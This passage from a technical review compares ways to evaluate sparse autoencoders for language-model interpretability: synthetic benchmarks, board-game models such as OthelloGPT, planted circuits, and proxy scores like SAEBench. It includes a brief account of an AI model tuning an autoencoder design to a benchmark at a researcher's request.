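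Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 and MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 1,536 and 256, where fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, while the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit had evidently learned to reduce its error by using accidental overlaps between features. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, the higher explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

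### An experiment with the opposite ranking

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler data and got much worse results. They planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and no correlations or hierarchy. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct average number active at a time. For each planted feature, they measured how similar the closest learned direction was to it.

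When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only 3 with a similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these three designs explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of examples to 0.0003%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%.

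Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features. The experiment supports this, but explaining 67% of the variance is less impressive than it sounds, because the data contain no noise and the true features with the right strengths would reproduce every activation exactly. An evaluator who knew this would see the unexplained third as a sign of failure. With a real model, nobody knows how much of the variance the true features would explain.

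The low recovery rates also depend on counting every feature equally. Feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a few common features account for most of the activity. If an autoencoder found exactly the most common 8% of features, it would cover about 55% of all feature activations. The most common 43% would cover almost 99%. TopK's result is therefore close to complete for studying typical inputs, but poor for finding a rare and dangerous concept.

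Rare features are hard to learn because they seldom contribute to training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent updates an isolated feature's direction, on average, in proportion to how often the feature occurs. Adam, the usual training algorithm, reduces this imbalance between common and rare features but doesn't remove it. The most common features in Korznikov and colleagues' data are about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest, compared with 800 times in SynthSAEBench, and about half of their features are rarer than the rarest one in SynthSAEBench.

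Matryoshka autoencoders therefore lead in one experiment and fail in the other. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with $k$ set to 20 and then to 100, and Matryoshka came last again. This weakens one possible explanation for the difference, which is that their own data lack the hierarchy of general and specific features that the Matryoshka design suits.

| Design | Variance explained, $k=20$ | MMCS, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | MMCS, $k=100$ |
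|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK's lead doesn't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, because they didn't test TopK. Matryoshka's last place is harder to reconcile with them. One likely reason is the combination of dictionary width and choice of score. MMCS averages over every true feature, including those with no latent. A dictionary of 4,096 latents could score only about 0.36 on SynthSAEBench even if every latent matched a feature perfectly, because the other 12,288 features would have only chance similarities of about 0.15. TopK's scores are far above this, so its dictionary must have been much wider. F1 and MCC, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use them, fall very little when a small dictionary leaves features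 out. Matryoshka learns general features first, which may be an advantage when the dictionary has room for only a quarter of the features but not when it has room for all of them.

Training details could matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka an extra loss to revive dead latents, and retuned JumpReLU for artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues used values of $k$ well below and well above the true average of 34. Training every design at both widths and reporting both kinds of score would show which of these differences matters. Vafaii and colleagues trained several designs on SynthSAEBench with one latent per feature, but not plain TopK.

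The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is also surprising, because one would expect BatchTopK to do better. In the data with equal frequencies, the number of active features varies between examples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only BatchTopK can adapt to this. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves fewer alternative solutions. A proof by Vafaii and colleagues may also be relevant. It shows that when two features overlap, no single weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to calculate the exact probability that one of them is present. This restriction applies to BatchTopK with a fixed threshold but not to TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on the other latents for the same input.

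TopK's advantage did not appear on the real language model Gemma-2-2B, where autoencoders with partly random weights came close to the fully trained one on the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage is an artefact of their simple synthetic data. But if autoencoders with partly random weights can score nearly as well as fully trained ones, the scores can't show whether TopK recovered real features, so its advantage could exist on Gemma-2-2B and go undetected.

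### Would a method that fails here fail on a real model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, as a lower bound. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are linear directions, and the benchmark's features are built that way. They argue that a design that fails even there has "little hope" on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect that more realistic data would only be harder.

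This inference is valid only if real activations are at least as hard in every way that matters. They may be easier because their features overlap less. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a direction's closest neighbour has an average similarity of about 0.36. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because real dictionaries often have that ratio. But in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same ratio gives 73,728 features and a similarity of only about 0.09. The overlap in their test is therefore about four times as large, because it uses so few dimensions. TopK solved the task when the frequencies were equal, so the task was solvable, but the other designs' failure is weak evidence about a model with thousands of dimensions.

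SynthSAEBench is more realistic in this respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its overlap is roughly what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows the true number of features, but the overlap changes slowly with that number because it depends on its logarithm. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the overlap is about 0.13 with a billion features and 0.10 with a million.

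Real features also may not point in random directions. In the benchmark, each feature is spread thinly over all 768 coordinates, so a single coordinate has no meaning on its own. This matches what many researchers believed about the neurons of real networks. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in a vision network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and described neurons as an unnatural unit for human understanding.

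Two publications from late 2026 challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that single neurons are mostly understandable, and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, researchers at Anthropic report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This finding still allows a neuron to respond to cats in one picture and cars in another.

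If these findings hold more widely, real activations have a structure that SynthSAEBench lacks. Features that each have their own neuron don't overlap in those neurons' layer, which should make them easier for any autoencoder to find. A method could also use the neurons to initialize its dictionary. Such a method might work well on a real model but fail on the benchmark, where the coordinates carry no information about the features.

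The consequences for existing results are less clear. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The stream's coordinates are not neurons, but each neuron adds a fixed direction to it, so a list of understandable neurons would provide at least some candidate features. However, a neuron with one main function may also have minor ones, and a neuron that people can understand isn't necessarily one of the units the network computes with.

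Real activations are probably harder in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features may not be linear directions, that real dependencies are more complex than the hierarchy and correlations they model, and that real activations may have properties nobody has thought to include. Because real data is easier in some ways and harder in others, the benchmark is not a strict lower bound. A poor result is still a good reason to look for a flaw in a method, especially if the flaw has a clear mechanism that also exists in real models. For example, matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between features, which occur in any model with more features than dimensions.

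Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also infer that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are linear. Their results show that current designs would have problems even if that assumption were true. The results can't show that it is true of language models, where the autoencoders could be flawed and the assumption could also be false.

### Five familiar patterns

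Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's positive argument for transfer is that their artificial data reproduce five patterns already known from language models:

1. Matryoshka autoencoders have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching pursuit reconstructs well but has poor latents.
3. Supervised probes detect concepts better than latents do.
4. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
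5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Some of these patterns are stronger evidence than others. Probes would probably win on almost any data because they use labels. When more latents are active, they usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms, whatever the data. The two patterns about Matryoshka and matching pursuit are more informative because they separate the quality of the latents from the quality of the reconstruction. They also persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that they don't depend on one particular choice of settings.

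Even so, the Matryoshka pattern does not always hold. Korznikov and colleagues found the reverse on the same artificial data, using different settings and a different score. Results on language models are also mixed. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders on real language models, Matryoshka did much better than other designs at separating features. Vafaii and colleagues trained autoencoders with 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B and found that Matryoshka beat BatchTopK at detecting concepts with a single latent but did worse on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit changes one property and leaves others alone.

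Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew all five patterns when they designed the benchmark. Its many settings include the number of features, their frequencies and the shape of the hierarchy, and nobody knows the right values for a language model. The two researchers could have adjusted these settings until the familiar patterns appeared. There is no sign that they did, but agreement with known results can't rule it out.

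A prediction made in advance would be much stronger evidence. Researchers could rank five new designs on SynthSAEBench, publish the ranking, and only then train the designs on a language model. Five designs can be ranked in 120 ways, so a random guess would get the full ranking right less than 1% of the time. A correct prediction would be hard to explain by luck or by adjusting the benchmark to fit the results.

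The existing results suggest some predictions. As the number of dimensions fell, matching pursuit's reconstruction advantage grew and its latents got worse, so the same should happen in language models with narrower layers, other things being equal. Standard L1 autoencoders, otherwise mediocre, had the best MCC when the features' strengths varied most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can't explain this result, which makes it worth testing, because nobody would have designed the benchmark to produce it.

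Such a test would still need a good measure of success on the language model. F1 and MCC require the true features, and the available substitutes are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that even the most reliable substitute it tested separates variants of the same design poorly. The test could therefore give the wrong result for a prediction about small differences.

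### A design that Claude tuned to the benchmark

Chanin also gives an example of optimizing directly for a benchmark. He asked Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench and let it run experiments in a loop. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, about the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

Claude made five changes to a Matryoshka autoencoder. It began training with more active latents than the target and gradually reduced the number. It restricted how the nested groups of latents influence one another during training, and sorted the latents by how often they activate. It gave slightly more weight to badly reconstructed examples. It also added a correction step to the encoder, adapted from LISTA, a 2010 method for finding sparse codes quickly. Some of these ideas came from Chanin or his existing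 code, but Claude found the LISTA paper and the weighting of examples by itself.

The correction step works by checking the first reconstruction. If $h$ are the latents' scores before selection and $f$ are the selected latents, the encoder computes the remaining error and adjusts the scores:

$$r = a - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - W_{\mathrm{dec}}f, \qquad h' = h + 0.3\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,r.$$

It then selects the latents again from $h'$. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and only the first is active, with strength 1. If the encoder measures the activation along each feature's direction, the scores are 1 and 0.5. If it selects both latents, the reconstruction contains an extra 0.5 times the second direction, so the error is −0.5 times that direction. The correction lowers the true latent's score by 7.5%, to 0.925, and the false latent's by 30%, to 0.35, so a threshold of 0.4 now separates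 them.

This should help wherever features overlap, including in language models. But when Chanin tried it on language models, the setting of 0.3 that worked best on the benchmark seemed to break the autoencoder. With smaller corrections, he couldn't distinguish any improvement from noise. He considers some of the other changes almost certain to help, especially sorting the latents by frequency, but had not been able to show this decisively. Testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing, because the noisy scores require many training runs.

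Chanin suspects that part of the success came from over-fitting to one artificial model, and he planned to test the design on a set of models with different properties. Over-fitting is plausible because Claude could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. The benchmark can generate unlimited new activations, but they all share the same features, frequencies and hierarchy, so testing on them wouldn't expose a design that suits only these properties. Tuning an image model on dSprites has the same problem, because new images would have the same five factors.

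Another researcher replied that a different set of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989. This is higher than the supervised probes' average, so that average is not an upper limit. The agents' method removes each latent whose absence would not noticeably worsen the reconstruction, which discards about a third of the active latents. The researcher had not yet tested the method with SAEBench.

### A design that did well on both

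The clearest positive case is BeFOND, an autoencoder that Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, introduced in October 2026. It also corrects its first guess, but repeatedly and without a separate encoder. Each latent has a probability of being active, and overlapping latents lower one another's probabilities. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to deciding whether rain or a sprinkler wet the grass. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely, and the grass is no longer good evidence for the sprinkler.

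BeFOND also changes the dictionary's update to divide out how often each feature is active, so under idealised conditions the dictionary learns rare and common features at the same rate. On SynthSAEBench, it recovered the features better than the other designs in the comparison, and its advantage grew with the overlap. It was also the best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features when the dictionary had one latent per feature.

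Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on one layer of Gemma-2-2B with up to 524,288 latents. At the largest size, classifiers that used a single latent averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka, the next best of the designs they trained. RAVEL tests whether changing the latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. BeFOND scored 0.827 on this test, and BatchTopK, the next best design with the same training data, scored 0.748. This difference is large compared with the variation between training runs, which was below 0.005 for both designs.

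As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, BeFOND's accuracy with a single latent rose by 1.8 percentage points, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka each gained about 0.6. This fits the explanation from the artificial data, since larger dictionaries have to learn rarer features. This result is closer to a real prediction than the five familiar patterns, because it concerns a new design and follows from a mechanism that Vafaii and colleagues had tested separately. However, they published both sets of results together, so readers can't tell how much the language-model results influenced the design.

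The comparison also covers only one layer of one model. Vafaii and colleagues trained all the designs on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which favours methods that learn quickly. BeFOND also beat released JumpReLU autoencoders trained on 8 billion tokens, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on the short training, though those autoencoders used differently prepared activations. The differences in accuracy were smaller when each classifier used five latents instead of one, and the ranking on other measures of classification changed with dictionary size.

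## Can trained networks supply known features of their own?

Some networks are a middle ground between synthetic activations and ordinary language models. Their activations come from training, but researchers can partly infer what they should represent from their task or construction. For example, a network that predicts legal chess moves probably has to track the pieces. Researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds that information, although the network may not store it in the form they expect.

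### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model is never given the board, but whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where.

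The obvious ground truth is whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes predicted these labels poorly, while small neural networks predicted them accurately, so the representation appeared to be nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. The table shows each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

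| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product of two numbers. Let $m$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour is then $mt$, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product, so a linear probe can't find the colour even if the activation contains both numbers. The 75% accuracy is only slightly better than a probe would get by recognising the empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc. About 34 of the 64 squares are occupied on average, so such a probe would be right about 73% of the time.

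To check that the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations to "flip" a disc. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change.

The wrong labels could have made a perfect sparse autoencoder look bad. Suppose a latent is active exactly when square e4 holds "my" disc, and an evaluator scores it against the label "black on e4". If each player is to move half of the time, the latent's precision and recall are both about 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.5 instead of 1. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. An experiment revealed a better description in this case, but they doubt that there is always one natural choice. For example, if a network computes gravity from the square of a distance, it is unclear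 whether the feature is the distance or its square.

Even a correct description of the board may not explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, OthelloGPT often predicts the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use simpler rules when few squares are empty. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study by Vafa and others in which a version trained on championship games could predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that led to the same board.

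However, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features, so these features are not specific to one network.

### Two scores for chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tests sparse autoencoders on OthelloGPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game. They used only activations from just before white's move, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing.

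Their list of known features has one yes-or-no property for each type of piece on each square, such as "white knight on f3". This gives 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. For chess they also tested strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, meaning that it can't move without exposing its king.

**Coverage** measures whether each property has a latent of its own. A latent counts as active if it exceeds a chosen fraction $t$ of its maximum value. The evaluator finds the latent and threshold that best detect each property $g$, and averages their F1 scores over the set $G$ of properties:

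$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{t}\max_i F_1(f_i, t; g).$$

**Board reconstruction** measures how well the latents together describe the position. Using 1,000 games, the evaluator lists the properties that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, the evaluator assumes that a property is present whenever a latent that detects it is active, and calculates the F1 score of the resulting board.

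A dictionary whose latents fuse several features, like the "blue square" latent in Leask and colleagues' example, can do well on reconstruction but badly on coverage. Suppose a latent is active only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, and 30% of positions with the pawn also have the knight. The latent detects the pawn with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, so its F1 for the pawn is only 0.46. But other latents may combine the pawn with other pieces, and together they could detect it every time, so reconstruction can still be good.

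The table shows the best scores for the pieces on the board.

| Game and score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(A second table in the paper gives the chess autoencoders lower scores, 0.41 and 0.67.)

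The autoencoders clearly found some of what the networks had learned, but they missed or mixed many features that a linear probe could read. The gap in Othello coverage may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues found that the scoring software averages over 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares that always count as zero, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 was computed this way, the average over the other 128 properties is 0.78.

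The untrained network is an important baseline because the list of moves alone reveals some properties. The reconstruction score for whether the player to move still has a queen was 0.97 with the trained chess network and 0.95 with an untrained one. The scores for whether the player is in check were 1.00 and 0.00. Pieces that haven't moved can also inflate reconstruction scores, because early in a game the length of the move list is enough to guess most of the board. An autoencoder on the first layer of the chess model scored 0.52 when the evaluator counted pieces on their starting squares, but 0.01 when it excluded them.

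The opposite problem arises when the network lacks the feature. Linear probes had an F1 of only 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. An autoencoder with no latent for pins may therefore be representing the network accurately.

### Whether the board-game rankings carry over

Karvonen and colleagues used their scores to compare designs. Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, had better coverage than standard ones. Training standard autoencoders with p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty to bring it closer to counting the active latents, also improved coverage. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were about equal on the usual proxy metrics.

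In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), board-game scores failed to predict the Matryoshka design's advantage on language models. On the board games, Matryoshka autoencoders were about as good as four other designs when at most 150 latents were active, and somewhat worse when more were. On SAEBench's language-model tests, they were much better at separating features. One possible reason for the difference is that the main board properties are all equally specific, while the Matryoshka design suits features that range from general to specific. The paper also suggests that the board-game scores dropped because 150 active latents is a lot for activations with only 512 coordinates.

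The board-game scores can still separate other designs. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on OthelloGPT with roughly equal numbers of active latents, between 184 and 260, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. They also tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the latents change from one move to the next. This measure ranked an illegal move above a legal one 75% of the time with the best design, a Gated autoencoder, and 68% of the time with the original activations. They did not test whether the eight designs rank the same way on an ordinary language model. Even the Othello ranking is uncertain, because their autoencoders came from two sources with different training data scales.

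Other researchers now use similar checks during development. *Playing Dumb* (2026) compares autoencoders for the chess model Maia-2 with 93 labelled chess concepts, because low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured the structure of chess. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) applies the coverage score to a model designed to have readable features.

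Networks trained on artificial languages also have partly known features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained small transformers on sentences from a formal grammar whose core concepts are parts of speech. SpaDE, which assigns inputs to nearby learned prototypes, was the only design tested whose latents for different parts of speech did not activate together. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) used sequences from a random process with known hidden states and found that a sparse autoencoder did not help recover the transitions between states. Nobody appears to have checked whether either result predicts how methods rank on ordinary language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for the geometric patterns that hidden-state processes produce in small ones, but could not confirm what the patterns meant because natural text has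 no labels for hidden states.

### One known task in an ordinary language model

Another approach keeps the ordinary language model and restricts the text. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had identified the parts of the network that perform this task. For this task, three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

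Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar a$. The activation for the example is then approximately

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{once = Mary}} + u_{\text{twice = John}} + u_{\text{order = Mary first}}.$$

To change Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction from the activation and added Anna's. They compared the model's prediction after this edit with its prediction when given the activation from a sentence that really contains Anna. The two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every part of the network they tested.

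This simple averaging works because the attributes are independent in these sentences. If Mary usually appeared with John, the average for Mary would include part of John's direction. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions together by least squares. *SAGE* (2024) uses this method to evaluate larger autoencoders.

The supervised dictionary served as a standard for sparse autoencoders in three tests:

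1. Whether the model can still do the task with the reconstructed activations, and fails without them.
2. Whether changing a few latents can change one attribute.
3. Whether the active latents correspond to attribute values or simple combinations of them.

Only the third test requires the latents to match the chosen attributes, so a dictionary that divides the information differently can still pass the other two.

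In the first test, autoencoders trained on sentences from the task were worse than the supervised dictionary, but not drastically. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text were worse still. In the second test, changing up to six latents of a task-specific autoencoder could alter the order of the names, but had only a small effect on the name that appears once. With the web-text autoencoders, a noticeable effect often required changing 32 latents or more, which was no better than with task-specific autoencoders whose directions stayed random throughout training. Both kinds of trained autoencoder nevertheless had many interpretable latents, so finding an interpretable latent doesn't guarantee that changing it will control the model.

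Makelov and colleagues also found two errors that they could reproduce on artificial data. One part of the network uses both names, but the autoencoders learned many latents for the name that appears once and few for the other. The directions for the name that appears once were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the autoencoders found more latents for the other name. The autoencoders also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents without a clear meaning. In a simple model with two clusters of activations, a dictionary with many partly random latents can have a lower training loss than the ideal one with two, so training can favor this kind of splitting. Both are examples of transfer in the other direction, in which an error on a real model led to an artificial test of its cause.

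The method needs a list of attributes that fits the network's computation, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a very different list might fit equally well. Karvonen and colleagues say the method requires too much prior knowledge of the network to scale. Makelov and colleagues also tested it on just one task in one model, with autoencoders they had not tuned exhaustively.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with several tasks and larger models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It swaps features between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as it would if the features stored a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. A supervised method that learns directions for each variable did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than single coordinates of the activations. The advantage of supervised features over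 sparse autoencoders therefore holds beyond GPT-2 Small. Neither study establishes a ranking of autoencoder designs.

### Planting a circuit through training

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. One way to get a network with a known circuit is to write the circuit by hand. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The transformer follows the program exactly, but most of its weights and activations are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. A method that works on such a network might fail on a trained one.

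*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a new network to follow the program's steps. Suppose a program adds $a$ and $b$, and then adds $c$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the intermediate sum is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 0), the intermediate sum is 9. If we run the program on the first input but replace its intermediate sum with 9, the output becomes 12. The researchers assign a component of the network to this sum. They then run the network on the first input, but replace the component's activation with its activation on the second input. Training penalises the network unless its output is also 12, which forces the component to carry the sum.

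An older version of this training left the other components alone, and they often affected the output too. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty. If $H$ is the program, $N$ the network, $b$ the original input and $s$ the input that supplies the replacement, the two penalties are

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

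Here $V$ is a variable in the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to it, $U$ is a component with no assigned role, and $y_b$ is the correct output. The second term penalizes any change caused by swapping $U$. Training also included the usual loss for wrong answers and continued until the network passed every swap in the validation data.

InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on the task with Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues consider them more realistic than compiled networks because their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and because ACDC, a method that finds circuits by removing connections one at a time, behaves more as it does on normally trained networks. But each network is small and performs only one task. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of swapping them, components outside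 the planted circuits affected the output. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn what to remove. Earlier tests on circuits identified by hand had found no clear difference between the two methods. However, the InterpBench networks have unusually small gradients, perhaps because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them. This could put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage, so the ranking may partly reflect how the circuits were planted.

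*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench to a different problem. It gives a language-model agent the location of a circuit and has the agent explain what each component does. The correct answers for 163 components in 84 circuits come from the original programs.

### A planted circuit beside ordinary models

Mueller and colleagues allow a direct comparison of rankings. They trained a network with a planted circuit for the task with Mary and John, and tested circuit-finding methods on it and on ordinary language models. For the planted circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Ordinary models have no known circuit, so the researchers keep only the connections that a method ranks highest and measure the share $f$ of the model's preference for the right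 answer that remains. They repeat this for circuits $C_k$ that contain a fraction $k$ of all connections. The score is the average distance from perfect preservation,

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where 0 is best. Most of the methods estimate what happens when the activation passing along a connection changes to its value for another sentence, to an average, or to a learned constant.

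| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5-0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimated effect, other sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimated effect, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Estimated effect, learned constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Refined estimate, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
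| Refined estimate, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Estimated effect of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Refined estimate for whole components | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of connected components' vectors | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

With the random baseline excluded, the planted circuit's ranking has a rank correlation of −0.03 with the ranking on GPT-2 Small and 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen. The correlation between the two ordinary models' rankings is 0.47, so the planted circuit predicted the ranking on Qwen better than a test on GPT-2 Small would have.

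These figures depend heavily on one method, measuring the exact effect of each connection, which came first on GPT-2 Small but last on the planted circuit, where it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have scored lower because they gave it fewer examples. Without it, the planted circuit's correlation is 0.35 with GPT-2 Small and 0.58 with Qwen, compared with 0.89 between the two ordinary models. With only nine or ten methods, all of these correlations are imprecise.

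Differences in scoring may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Estimates based on averages or learned constants did well on the planted circuit but less well on the ordinary models, especially GPT-2 Small. The evaluation on the ordinary models replaces activations with their values for another sentence, which favours methods that make the same replacement. The planted circuit's score doesn't favour those methods, because it compares connections with the known answer. The planted circuit's scores could therefore be accurate for these methods, but this can't be checked on the ordinary models because their true circuits are unknown.

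*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

These comparisons concern methods for finding circuits. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because their networks have too few features for the results to mean much. They suggest training networks that contain many circuits at once, which would make superposition more likely and better test whether an autoencoder recovers the planted variables.

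## How far can scores on real language models be trusted?

Researchers know at least some of the true factors in board games and planted circuits, but they have no list of them for an ordinary language model processing ordinary text, so they compare sparse autoencoders by proxy metrics. *SAEBench*, the standard benchmark for this, trained more than 200 autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and gave them all the same tests.

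### What the scores measure

The most common proxy is reconstruction, for example how well the language model still predicts the next word when the autoencoder's output replaces the activation. *SAEBench* shows why this is not enough with the extreme example of an autoencoder that has unlimited latents but only one active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each input its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. The other tests therefore examine the latents themselves.

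Sparse probing tests whether a labelled concept, such as French text or a person's profession, has a latent of its own. The evaluator compares each latent's average activation on texts with and without the concept, keeps the $k$ latents with the largest difference, and trains a linear classifier on them. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets. A later version has 113 tasks and tunes the classifier more carefully.

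Automated interpretation uses a language model in place of a human reader. The model describes a latent from texts that activate it. It then receives the description and 14 other texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random texts that seldom activate it, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time.

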